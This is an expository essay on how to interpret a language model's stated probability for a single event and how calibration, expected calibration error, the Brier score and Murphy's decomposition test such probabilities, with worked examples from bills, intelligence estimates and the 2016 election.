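# What a language model's stated probability means and how calibration tests it

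## What a probability for a single event can mean

Suppose that in March someone asks a language model whether a particular bill will become law by 31 December, and the model answers "70%". That answer is a *stated probability*, meaning a number or word that a person or model gives in answer to a question to express how likely something is. By the end of the year the bill will either be law or not, and neither outcome corresponds to 70%, so it is unclear what the number describes.

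Weather forecasts raised the same puzzle before language models did. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) describes a survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Some thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. Others thought the figure meant the amount of rain or, in the case of a woman in Berlin, the share of clouds that are black. The standard meteorological interpretation is that rain follows on three in ten days when the weather is like today's.

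### How a model comes to write a number

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From all the text so far it computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the *temperature*, is a setting that the user or the developer chooses. The program then draws a token at random in accordance with these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts again. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the token with the highest score, and a high one spreads them out. This is why the same question can bring different answers on different runs.

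There are at least four things that "70%" could be taken for:

- a frequency in the world: 70% of the bills in some group become law
- the share of repeated runs in which the model, asked for a yes or a no, would answer yes
- a token probability, that is, the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text
- a degree of belief: how strongly an agent holds a claim to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1 (philosophers also say "credence")

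These four quantities are easy to confuse because they can all happen to equal 0.7. Suppose that "Yes" has a score of 2, "No" has a score of 1, and every other token has a negligible chance. The probability of "Yes" is 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. The share of runs that end in "yes" changes with the temperature too, even though nothing about the bill has changed. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the token probability of "Yes" may be close to 1 once the text contains "so the bill will probably pass", even if the reasoning was full of doubts.

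The probability a model writes in its answer differs from both its token probabilities and the share of runs in which it answers yes. After the words "The probability is", a model might give the token "70" a probability of 0.4 and "65" a probability of 0.25. The 0.4 is the probability that the model writes "70", not a probability about the bill. The share of yes answers doesn't have to match the written number either. A forecaster who is 70% confident in a claim and must answer yes or no will be right most often by always answering yes, so a hundred yeses in a hundred runs is consistent with a stated 70%. Token probabilities and run shares may still be useful measures of something like a degree of belief, but that is a separate question from what the written number means.

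### Frequencies and the single case

On the simplest theory of probability, called finite frequentism, an event's probability is just its frequency, the share of cases in a class in which it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists the theory's difficulties. A fair coin can land heads in nine of ten tosses, and the theory then makes its probability of heads 0.9. If a coin is tossed only once, its probability of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever its shape. The same problem applies to the bill, because this legislature gets only one chance to pass it by this date.

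Some frequentists instead define the probability as the limit that m/n approaches as n grows without end. Nobody has ever observed an infinite sequence of trials, so the limit has to be hypothetical. It is the value that m/n would approach if the trials went on forever. This is hard to imagine even for a coin, which would wear out, and harder for the bill, because the same legislature would have to take up the same proposal endlessly with no memory of having done so before.

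The mathematician Richard von Mises, who worked out the most careful version of this theory, accepted the consequence. He allowed probabilities only relative to a *collective*, an infinite sequence in which the frequency has a limit and keeps that limit in any infinite subsequence picked by a rule that uses only earlier results. A single person is not a collective, so von Mises wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know that person's health in detail. By this standard the model's 70% has no meaning either, so it can't be right or wrong. But the standard is very severe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a million people are not an infinite sequence either, so the phrase ought to be just as meaningless for all the customers of an insurance company.

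Hans Reichenbach was also a frequentist, but he did not want to give up single cases, since those are what people have to act on. He treated a single-case probability as shorthand. The frequency belongs to a class, and we transfer it to one member as a "weight", which we use to decide how far to rely on a guess about that member, much as a gambler uses odds. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If a case falls into two overlapping classes and there are no statistics for the overlap, he thought no formula would help and one had to collect more data.

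### The reference class problem

Reichenbach's advice quickly runs into a problem. Dawid asks for the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer with plenty of mortality data can sort people by age, sex, smoking, fruit and alcohol intake and physical activity, and take the death rate among those who match Sam. This group is Sam's *reference class*, the group whose frequency is applied to a single case. Sorting by other characteristics would give a different rate, which would describe its own group just as accurately. Adding characteristics does not obviously help, because fewer and fewer people match, until only Sam is left and the frequency is 0 or 1.

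Sometimes neither class is narrower than the other. In another of Dawid's examples, a student named Karl is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose that Karl fails 10% of the exams he takes and that 60% of students fail statistics. Both figures are relevant, but it is far from obvious how to combine them. The same difficulty arises with bills if, say, 5% of all bills introduced become law, 40% of those that clear a committee do, and 80% of those that the majority's leaders support do. The model's 70% need not equal any of these figures.

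The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability that is meant to guide belief, not only frequentism. Each has to give a probability for the case at hand, and that probability depends on how one describes the case. A propensity theorist has to specify the kind of set-up that has the propensity. Someone who counts equally possible cases has to choose how to divide them up, and someone who measures how far the evidence supports a claim has to decide what counts as evidence. The interpretations that avoid the problem place almost no constraint on what a person may believe, so they offer no guidance.

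Every person belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor can match the outcomes in all of them. So if risk scores match outcomes on average within one group, that match does not determine what a score means for each member. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, finds that writers on fair algorithms still often assume it does.

### Degree of belief as a fair price

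If "70%" is a degree of belief, we need to say what believing something to degree 0.7 means. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who did most to develop the idea in the 1920s, thought the phrase "degree of belief" meant nothing without such an explanation. Richard Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, quotes Ramsey's comparison with an interval of time, which "has no precise meaning unless we specify how it is to be measured". Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how it guides action, particularly betting.

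The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made the price of a bet into a definition. Take a ticket that pays $1 if the bill becomes law by 31 December and nothing otherwise. Your degree of belief that it will become law is the price, as a fraction of the dollar, at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. At 70 cents, someone who believes to degree 0.7 expects to gain nothing and lose nothing:

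0.7 × $0.30 − 0.3 × $0.70 = 0

If a bettor's prices break the laws of probability, an opponent can offer a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses the bettor money whatever happens.

Taken literally, the definition has many problems, several of which Ramsey recognized. People may refuse to bet, or buy at one price and sell at another. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Placing a bet can also change how likely the event is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who bets heavily on sleeping well tonight and lies awake because of the bet. A common fix is to ask what price a person considers *fair*, whether or not they bet.

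Ramsey also had a more general method, which needs no money. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that yields B if the bill passes and C if it fails. If u measures how much the person values each result, then

degree of belief that the bill passes = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

Values of 7 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C give 0.7. The method still assumes an agent with preferences, and whether a language model has preferences or beliefs is a separate question. But a user can understand the model's answer without settling that question. Someone who asks about the bill can take "70%" as advice to treat 70 cents as the fair price, just as one might adopt a good weather forecaster's number without caring about the forecaster's state of mind.

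### The case for reading the number this way

The argument that "70%" expresses a degree of belief goes roughly as follows.

1. The user asked about this bill, and "70%" is an answer to that question.
2. This bill's own frequency of becoming law by 31 December is 0 or 1.
3. Larger classes of bills can have a frequency of 70%, but the bill belongs to many such classes, and their frequencies do not determine which class to use.
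4. Token probabilities and the share of runs that end in "yes" are facts about a program, and they would be the same facts if they had no connection with the bill's prospects.
5. A physical tendency of the legislature would at least concern this bill, but "70%" makes sense even where there is no tendency of that size.
6. A degree of belief concerns this very claim, can take any value from 0 to 1, changes with the evidence, and is of use to someone who has to act before December.

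Hence a degree of belief is the best available reading. This argument works by elimination, however, and it has left out one serious candidate. Some philosophers hold that there are *evidential* probabilities, facts about how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim regardless of what anyone believes. If such facts exist, "70%" might refer to one. This seems not to matter much here, because we want to know how strongly the evidence supports a claim so that we know how strongly to believe it. The number would still be a degree of belief, with the added claim that it is the correct one for that evidence.

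A defender of *propensities* will reject the premise about physical tendencies. A propensity is the disposition of a set-up to produce a certain outcome. Karl Popper wanted the notion to make sense of statements such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1600 years is 1/2". In a single-case version of the theory, the legislature as it stands in March has a disposition of strength 0.7 to pass the bill. This view is attractive because the number is objective and is about the bill itself. Critics usually object that nobody can say how to find the value of such a disposition, or test a claim about it, without relying on frequencies.

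What seems to me decisive against it as an account of meaning, though, is that people give probabilities for matters that are already settled.

In 2011 Barack Obama said of the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound that it had been "a 55/45 situation", because nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. Bin Laden was already either in the compound or not, so the 55% did not describe a physical tendency toward one outcome. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the simpler example of a coin that has landed but is hidden under someone's hand, where "50%" describes the speaker's ignorance. Similarly, someone who wakes from a long illness in January and has seen no news can still put 70% on the bill having become law. It would be odd if "70%" meant something different then than it did before the end of 31 December.

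A probability for a single event often comes from a base rate, such as the share of similar bills that pass, but it should also reflect what is known about that event. Angelina Jolie wrote that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and Dawid traces the figure to a testing company's statement that people with a faulty BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene have risks of "up to 87%". Suppose that 70% of bills like ours pass, and that in April the chair of the relevant committee promises to block ours. The share of past bills that passed is the same as in March, but anyone who still answers 70% has ignored the news. We could move the bill into the class of bills with a hostile chair, but choosing that class takes a judgement about this bill, and the base rate becomes an input to the answer. If a model instead writes "about 70% of bills that reach this stage become law", that is a claim about a frequency,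 and one can check it in the records today without waiting for December.

The arithmetic of checking forecasts doesn't depend on what the probabilities mean. Dawid's method compares a forecaster's probabilities with what actually happened, and it requires no "true probabilities" in the world and no particular view of what the forecaster's numbers are. But choosing to compare the numbers with outcomes already assumes something about what they mean. If "70%" meant the share of runs that end in "yes", the proper check would be to run the model again, and whether the bill passed would be irrelevant. The meaning also matters to a user in March who wants to know what to do with the number now. Dawid says of the objective individual risks that a forecast might be trying to estimate that "there are no such things!", and when he considers what to say about a particular prisoner who is up for parole,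 he falls back on the odds at which he would be willing to bet.

Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat probabilities for individual patients as credences, or degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should bear on the judgement, and that calling the result a credence doesn't remove it. This seems correct, because we can know that "70%" is a degree of belief without knowing whether 40% would have been a better one. The laws of probability don't settle this either, since on their own they would let a person believe almost anything to almost any degree.

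### How a frequency can be evidence for a degree of belief

Part of what is missing is a link between beliefs and facts about the world. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, supplied one in 1980 with what he called the Principal Principle. Lewis believed in objective single-case chances as well as in degrees of belief, and the principle connects the two. Let C be a reasonable set of initial degrees of belief, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any admissible evidence that is compatible with X. Then

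C(A | X and E) = x

If you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, your degree of belief that it will land heads should be 0.5, as long as your other evidence is *admissible*. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. The record of earlier tosses is normally admissible, but a reliable witness's report of how this toss landed is not. Someone who has heard that report should base their belief on it, whatever the chance was beforehand.

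Lewis uses an example to show how frequencies affect what you should expect. A coin has an off-centre weight, it has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses, and duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. You nevertheless remain certain that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. Your confidence in heads should then also be 50%. Your certainty about the chance is probably unreasonable, but while you hold it, the 86 heads can't change what you expect, because they could do so only by changing what you believe about the chance. Someone less certain would take these frequencies as evidence that the coin favours heads, and would therefore expect heads more strongly.

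Usually we are unsure of the chance, and then the degree of belief is an average over the possibilities. In another of Lewis's examples, someone believes to degree 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50%, to degree 0.22 that it is 35%, and to degree 0.51 that it is 80%. That person should expect heads to degree

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

The same calculation applies to the bill, if there is such a thing as the chance that a legislature passes it. Suppose a forecaster believes to degree 0.6 that the bill's chance is 80%, and to degree 0.4 that it is 55%. The forecaster should then answer (0.6 × 80%) + (0.4 × 55%) = 70%, while being certain that the chance is not 70%. So a sincere "70%" cannot always be a report of the chance.

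People who doubt that a bill has any such chance can still learn from frequencies. De Finetti proved that if you regard a series of cases as interchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to you, then you should adopt their long-run frequency as your degree of belief about each one when you learn it. Whether you regard cases as interchangeable depends on what you know, so new information can change your judgement. If all you know about Karl is that he is one of the students, and 60% of them fail statistics, then 0.6 is a sensible degree of belief that he will fail. If you then learn that he is unusually bright, your degree of belief should fall, even though the 60% figure is still accurate.

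## What one outcome can show about a stated probability

Suppose the bill becomes law in November. That doesn't show that the model's stated probability of 70% was right, because the bill could also have passed if 20% or 95% had been the better number, and it could have failed under any of the three. No result could match 70%, since the bill can only pass or fail.

A single outcome can prove a stated probability wrong only if that probability was 0% or 100%. For example, if a forecast gives a bill a 100% chance of passing and the bill fails, the forecast was wrong. Any probability between 0% and 100% allows for both results.

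### Popper on falsifiability

Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must be one that observations could contradict, and he saw that probability was a serious problem for this view. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) considers the hypothesis that a coin lands heads half the time in a long series of tosses. If it landed heads every time, we would soon abandon the hypothesis in practice, but the tosses wouldn't contradict it, because a fair coin can produce any finite run of heads. A run of twenty has a probability of about one in a million, but anyone who tosses a fair coin for long enough should expect to see one. So no finite number of observations can falsify or prove the hypothesis.

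But scientists do reject probability hypotheses. According to Popper, they can do this because they have decided to treat extremely improbable events as ruled out. Without such a decision, chance could explain anything. Someone could claim that particles move at random, and that the law of gravity only seems to hold because we live in a lucky stretch of a very long history. Popper therefore proposed that scientists never attribute a reproducible effect to an accumulation of accidents. He accepted that the molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly crowd into one part of it. A physicist who saw this happen once, though, could not make it happen again, and so would never know whether the observation had been a mistake.

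This rule suits physics, where an experiment may involve an enormous number of molecules and other people can repeat it. It does not help with the bill, because nobody can rerun the legislature's year and a failure that had a 30% chance is not extremely improbable. By Popper's standard, neither the bill's passage nor its failure would refute the model's 70%.

### Comparing two forecasters

The outcome can still be evidence, as long as there is a rival forecast to compare. Suppose that Ann says 90% and Bob says 60%. If the bill passes, Ann gave the actual result 1.5 times as much probability as Bob did:

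0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

If it fails, Bob had given that result a probability of 0.4 and Ann only 0.1:

0.4 / 0.1 = 4

These numbers are *likelihood ratios*. Multiplying one by the odds you gave beforehand gives your new odds. If you thought Ann's number and Bob's were equally likely to be the right one, the odds become 1.5 to 1 in favour of Ann's after the bill passes, which gives hers a probability of 60%. If the bill fails, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of Bob's, which leaves Ann's with 20%. A failure shifts the odds more than a success does because Ann's forecast was closer to certainty than Bob's.

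A single outcome always favours the forecaster who gave it the highest probability. If Carl said 100% and the bill passes, the result favours him over Ann by 1.1 to 1 and over the model by 1.4 to 1, even if he knows nothing about the legislature. No rival can give an outcome a probability above 100%, so the evidence against the model's 70% is at most 1/0.7, or 1.4 to 1, if the bill passes, and at most 1/0.3, or 3.3 to 1, if it fails.

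### How slowly the evidence builds up

The ratios from several forecasts multiply if the events are independent. Suppose the model gives each of many bills a 70% chance of passing, a rival gives each 60%, and 70% is right. Every bill that passes multiplies the odds in the model's favour by 7/6, and every bill that fails multiplies them by 3/4. If seven of the first ten bills pass, the evidence favours the model by only 1.24 to 1.

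To find how many forecasts it takes to reach 20 to 1, it is easiest to work with logarithms, since these add up where the ratios multiply. The average gain per forecast is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216

and ln 20 is about 3.0, so on average it takes about 140 forecasts. Even then, luck matters a lot. In roughly one series of 140 forecasts in nine, the record would still favour the rival, who is wrong. Forecasters who disagree more are much easier to tell apart. If Ann kept saying 90% and Bob kept saying 60%, and Ann was right, about 13 forecasts would do. All of these figures are too optimistic if the bills share a fate, for instance because one election decides whether most of them pass.

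### Cournot's principle and betting against a forecaster

A single outcome can be more informative when the forecast is close to 0 or 1. Many mathematicians have connected probability with the world through *Cournot's principle*, which holds that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. In 1843, Augustin Cournot seems to have been the first to state explicitly that all of probability's power to predict comes from this principle. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) quotes Andrei Kolmogorov as saying that if an event's probability is very small, we can be practically certain that it won't occur when we carry out the experiment just once.

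The words "in advance" are essential to the principle. Without them, every bridge deal would contradict it, because there are about 5.4 × 10²⁸ ways to deal the cards and each one is almost impossible beforehand. Naming the event first solves this problem, but only if people don't name too many events. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) points out that someone who names enough improbable events makes it likely that at least one will happen.

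The statistician Glenn Shafer prefers to test forecasters by betting against them. In *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023), he says that such bets discredit a forecaster to the extent that they multiply the money at risk. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 1%, a ticket that pays $1 if it happens costs one cent. A bettor can buy 100 tickets for $1, and if the event happens, the tickets pay $100, which is 100 times the stake. If the forecaster's probability was right, there was only a 1% chance of this.

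*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) suggests that multiplying a stake by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. On this scale, one outcome can't discredit the model's 70%, because a bet against the bill at those odds turns $1 into $3.33 at most. No single outcome can multiply a stake by 5 if the forecast was strictly between 20% and 80%.

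Betting also makes it harder to cheat. Shafer (2026), in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, remarks that nobody is impressed by a winning bet that someone thinks of after the result, and that people remember that a real win may have been luck. Shafer's rules also require anyone who makes several separate bets against a forecaster to report them all together.

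Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events, and one of them happens. A bettor who staked $1 on each at those odds has spent $100 and gets $100 back, which is no evidence against the forecaster. The probability that at least one of the events would happen was 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But a bettor who mentions only the winning bet will seem to have multiplied the money by 100. The same kind of selection can mislead people who judge language models, because the models answer so many questions that anyone who looks for a 1% forecast that came true will probably find one.

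### When a miss is bad luck

Even when the bettor names the event in advance, a factor of 100 can exaggerate the case against the forecaster. *The Language of Betting* shows that the factor is a likelihood ratio, comparing the probability implied by the bet with the forecaster's. Staking everything on the event implies a probability of 100%, and there may have been no good reason for such certainty. If the serious alternative to 1% was 5%, the ratio is only 5 to 1.

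Our conclusion should depend on how much we trusted each number before the event. Suppose the forecaster's 1% came from a well-tested method, and we favoured it over the rival's 5% by 1,000 to 1. After the event we should still favour it by 200 to 1, and it is reasonable to call the miss bad luck. If we had no reason beforehand to prefer either number, we should now favour the rival's by 5 to 1.

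### Bin Laden's compound

In the spring of 2011, American officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports that the leader of the CIA team pursuing him put the probability as high as 95%, while the agency's deputy director for intelligence put it at 60%. Most people in the discussion said about 80%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%. President Obama settled on about fifty-fifty.

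Bin Laden was in the compound, but that is only weak evidence of whose probability was best. It favours the team leader's 95% over a sceptic's 40% by just 2.4 to 1, whereas an empty compound would have favoured the sceptic by 12 to 1. It favours Obama's later figure of 55% over a coin toss's 50% by only 1.1 to 1. Obama also gave that figure on television after the raid, so it would not count as a prediction stated in advance.

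Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's fifty-fifty was too low, for reasons that would be just as good if the soldiers had found an empty house. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% had seemed equally credible, the president should have taken their average, 69%. The lowest estimate deserved less weight because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to question the evidence.

In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay reads Obama's "50-50" as an acknowledgement that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, rather than as a probability. If Kay is right, there was no forecast to test. Obama's own comments show how easily a result can colour a judgement about what came before it. In *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"* (2011), a transcript published by The American Presidency Project, he says of gut instinct that "if it works, then you think, 'Boy, I had good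 instincts.'" If it doesn't, he says, you go back over all the warnings.

### The 2016 election

On the day of the 2016 US presidential election, Nate Silver's forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning. It listed the odds from other models and the betting markets, all lower. The table shows these odds, what a $1 bet on Trump would have returned at each, and how strongly his victory favours FiveThirtyEight's number over each of the others.

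| Forecast | Trump's chance | Return on $1 | Ratio in favour of 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | $3.45 | – |
| Betting markets | 18% | $5.56 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Other models | 15% | $6.67 | 1.9 to 1 |
| | 8% | $12.50 | 3.6 to 1 |
| | 2% | $50 | 14.5 to 1 |
| | under 1% | over $100 | over 29 to 1 |

Many people instead judged the forecasts by which side of 50% they fell on. The day after the election, Quanta Magazine (2016) wrote that Trump had made a mockery of all the modellers, Silver included, and that only Trump had forecast the result correctly. By that standard, a forecast of 49% would have been just as wrong as a forecast of 1%. Silver told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that a 30% chance is "a pretty likely occurrence" and that people shouldn't have been so surprised. If we treat Trump's confidence as a forecast of 100%, his victory favours it over FiveThirtyEight's forecast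 by 3.4 to 1, but anyone who is certain gets that advantage when the result goes their way, as Carl did with the bill.

The rule also penalizes good forecasters. If someone's 70% forecasts are right, the less likely result will happen in about 30% of cases, and the rule will count each of these as a mistake. A forecaster who said 70% hundreds of times and was never on the wrong side should have said a number much closer to 100%. The share of forecasts on the right side is informative over many questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that forecasters in a large tournament were on the correct side of 50% on an average of 75% of days, against 47% for chance. But this measure counts 51% and 99% as the same forecast.

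Trump's win in 2016 was fairly strong evidence against the models that gave him a 2% chance or less, and there are also reasons independent of the result to doubt such numbers. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) explains that the chance of upsets in several states together is much higher than the product of the chances in each. If a candidate has a 20% chance in each of three states, multiplying gives a 0.8% chance of winning all three. But when polls are wrong in one state, they are often wrong in the same direction in others. If the three states always went together, the chance would be 20%.

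Silver had a much worse result earlier in the campaign. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) reproduces the odds Silver gave Trump of winning the Republican nomination: 2% in August 2015, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in January. A bettor who backed Trump at the August odds would have multiplied the stake by 50. Someone who bought at 2 cents, sold at 5, bought again at 5, and so on up to the nomination would also have ended with 50 times the stake, so the later forecasts don't add four more failures.

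Silver acknowledged that the forecasts of Trump's nomination were hard to judge because the nomination was just one event. In a field of many candidates, somebody has to win, and the winner may well have looked unlikely at the start, so critics can single out that forecast afterwards. Yet Silver wrote, in a passage Grindley quotes in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake." His main reason was that the early odds had not come from a statistical model, which he thought might have been most of the problem. This flaw in the method seems a better basis for his verdict than the outcome alone.

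### The objection that unique events have no probability

A degree of belief does not need a series of similar events, so it can apply to an event that happens only once, such as the 2016 election or the vote on this bill. Some people would object that a unique event has no probability, and the objection has some force if "probability" means a frequency.

Friedman and Zeckhauser measure a person's probability for an event with an urn of red and black marbles. You adjust the mix until you are equally willing to bet on drawing a red marble or on the event, and the share of red marbles is then your probability. People often prefer to bet on an urn whose contents they know, so their choices may not reveal a consistent number. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this preference as a mistake in reasoning.

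Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* gives a different reply by asking whether people who refuse to give a probability really believe nuclear war was no more likely during the Cuban Missile Crisis than just afterwards, when the two sides had set up a hotline and signed a test ban treaty. This is a good argument that we can compare the likelihood of unique events, but it doesn't show that we can choose well between, say, 5% and 20%.

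Philip Tetlock, a psychologist quoted in the same post, argues that the objection can be tested. He suggests collecting events that intelligent people call unique, asking forecasters for probabilities, and waiting for the results. If the probabilities were meaningless, events rated at 90% should happen no more often than those rated at 30%.

Tetlock's Good Judgment Project ran something close to this test. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and studied over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. The questions covered topics such as pandemics, international negotiations and who would become president of Russia in 2012. Tetlock reports that across hundreds of allegedly unique events, the best forecasters' probabilities matched the results fairly well, and reliably over time. He concludes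 that perhaps these events "aren't so unique after all".

This is strong evidence against the claim that probabilities for such events carry no information. How far the finding extends is less clear, because a tournament can only score questions that resolve while it is running, and nobody has hundreds of resolved forecasts of nuclear war. A forecaster's success with elections and negotiations is some reason to listen to their forecast of a war, but how strong a reason depends on whether the same skills apply.

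## How calibration compares many probabilities with frequencies

One outcome is weak evidence about a stated probability, so the usual test pools many outcomes. We take every claim to which a forecaster gave 70%, wait until all of them are *resolved*, meaning that we know whether each is true, and count the true ones. The forecaster is *calibrated* if about 70% of these claims are true, about 20% of the claims given 20% are true, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid states the condition for the long run, in which 30% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 30% occur. Weather forecasters call the same property *reliability*.

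Calibration compares degrees of belief about different events with a single frequency. The forecaster may have given a 70% probability to each of three claims: that the bill would become law, that a merger would go through and that a river would flood before June. The frequency is the share of all such claims that proved true. It is not how often the bill passes, because no event happens twice.

Calibration uses an unusual reference class, made up of the claims to which one forecaster gave the same probability. Claims about a bill, a merger and a flood may have nothing else in common. For the bill, Reichenbach would instead have looked for the narrowest class of bills with reliable statistics.

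Written as a formula, calibration is the condition that

P(Y = 1 | p) = p

for every stated probability p that the forecaster uses, where Y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. When a question has more than two possible answers, there are several definitions that don't agree with one another, but Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, show that many of them coincide for yes-or-no claims.

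The formula treats the claims as draws from a larger population. Its left-hand side is the probability that a claim from this population is true, given that the forecaster gave it a probability of p. Nobody can observe that probability directly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models as forecasters, points out that we have to estimate it from the claims that have resolved.

### From a list of claims to a calibration curve

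For language models, the claims usually come from a *battery*, a set of questions with known answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, have a model answer each question and state a probability that its answer is correct, and a program then marks the answers. The alternative is a *track record*, a forecaster's dated predictions of events then unknown, together with their results. In both cases the procedure is the same:

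1. Write each claim as a pair, such as (0.7, 1) for a claim that got 70% and proved true, or (0.7, 0) for one that proved false.
2. Sort the pairs into groups with the same stated probability. If there are too many different numbers for this, use *bins*, such as 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on.
3. For each group, work out the average stated probability and the share of claims that were true.
4. Plot the share against the average and join the points.

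The result is a *calibration curve*, also called a reliability diagram. The curve of a perfectly calibrated record lies on the diagonal. Where the curve falls below the diagonal, the stated probabilities were too high.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) contains an early version of this comparison. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, sorted 85 rain forecasts into five groups by their stated probability. It rained in 7% of the cases with a forecast below 20%, in 10%, 29% and 40% of the cases in the next three groups, and in only half of the cases with a forecast of 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when the forecast was higher, so the forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. Brier suggested that they adjust their scale.

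### Expected calibration error

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the *expected calibration error* or ECE. It is the average distance between stated probability and frequency, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

Here N is the number of claims, n_b is the number in group b, p_b is the average stated probability of the claims in group b, and o_b is the share of those claims that were true.

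Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, give probabilities for the same 100 claims, of which 60 prove true.

- A says 0.9 on 50 claims, 45 of which are true, and 0.3 on the other 50, 15 of which are true.
- B says 0.6 on all 100.
- C says 0.99 where A said 0.9, and 0.2 where A said 0.3.

A and B are perfectly calibrated on this record, so their ECE is 0. C is 9 points too high on one half and 10 points too low on the other, which gives an ECE of

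0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.095

The bars in the formula, which remove minus signs, make a large difference here. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of calibration in language models, also reports a signed gap, the average stated probability minus the share of true claims. C's average is 0.595 and the share is 0.6, so its signed gap is −0.005. The signed gap is convenient for checking whether a model is too confident overall, but C's two errors almost cancel in it.

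ECE also doesn't measure how well stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones. B gave every claim the same number, so it didn't separate them at all. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a language model has an ECE of zero if it always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. Weather researchers knew this long before. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to contain much information.

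### The Brier score

The *Brier score* takes account of both things. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

where y_i is 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. A claim that got 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. For A, the sum is

45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 15

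and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.15. B's score is 0.24 and C's is about 0.159. So C, who is miscalibrated, does considerably better than B, whose calibration is perfect.

Brier's original version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score and makes the worst possible result 2 instead of 1. In the paper's example, it rained in three of ten cases, and the forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on today's scale). Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on today's scale). The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters expect their best score when they state their actual degrees of belief.

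### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. If ō is the share of all claims that are true, then

- miscalibration = Σ_k (n_k / N) × (o_k − p_k)²
- discrimination = Σ_k (n_k / N) × (o_k − ō)²
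- base-rate uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

with one group k for each number the forecaster uses. Miscalibration resembles ECE, except that it squares the gaps. *Discrimination*, which Murphy called "resolution", is larger when the claims in different groups come true at very different rates. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is greatest when half of the claims are true, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

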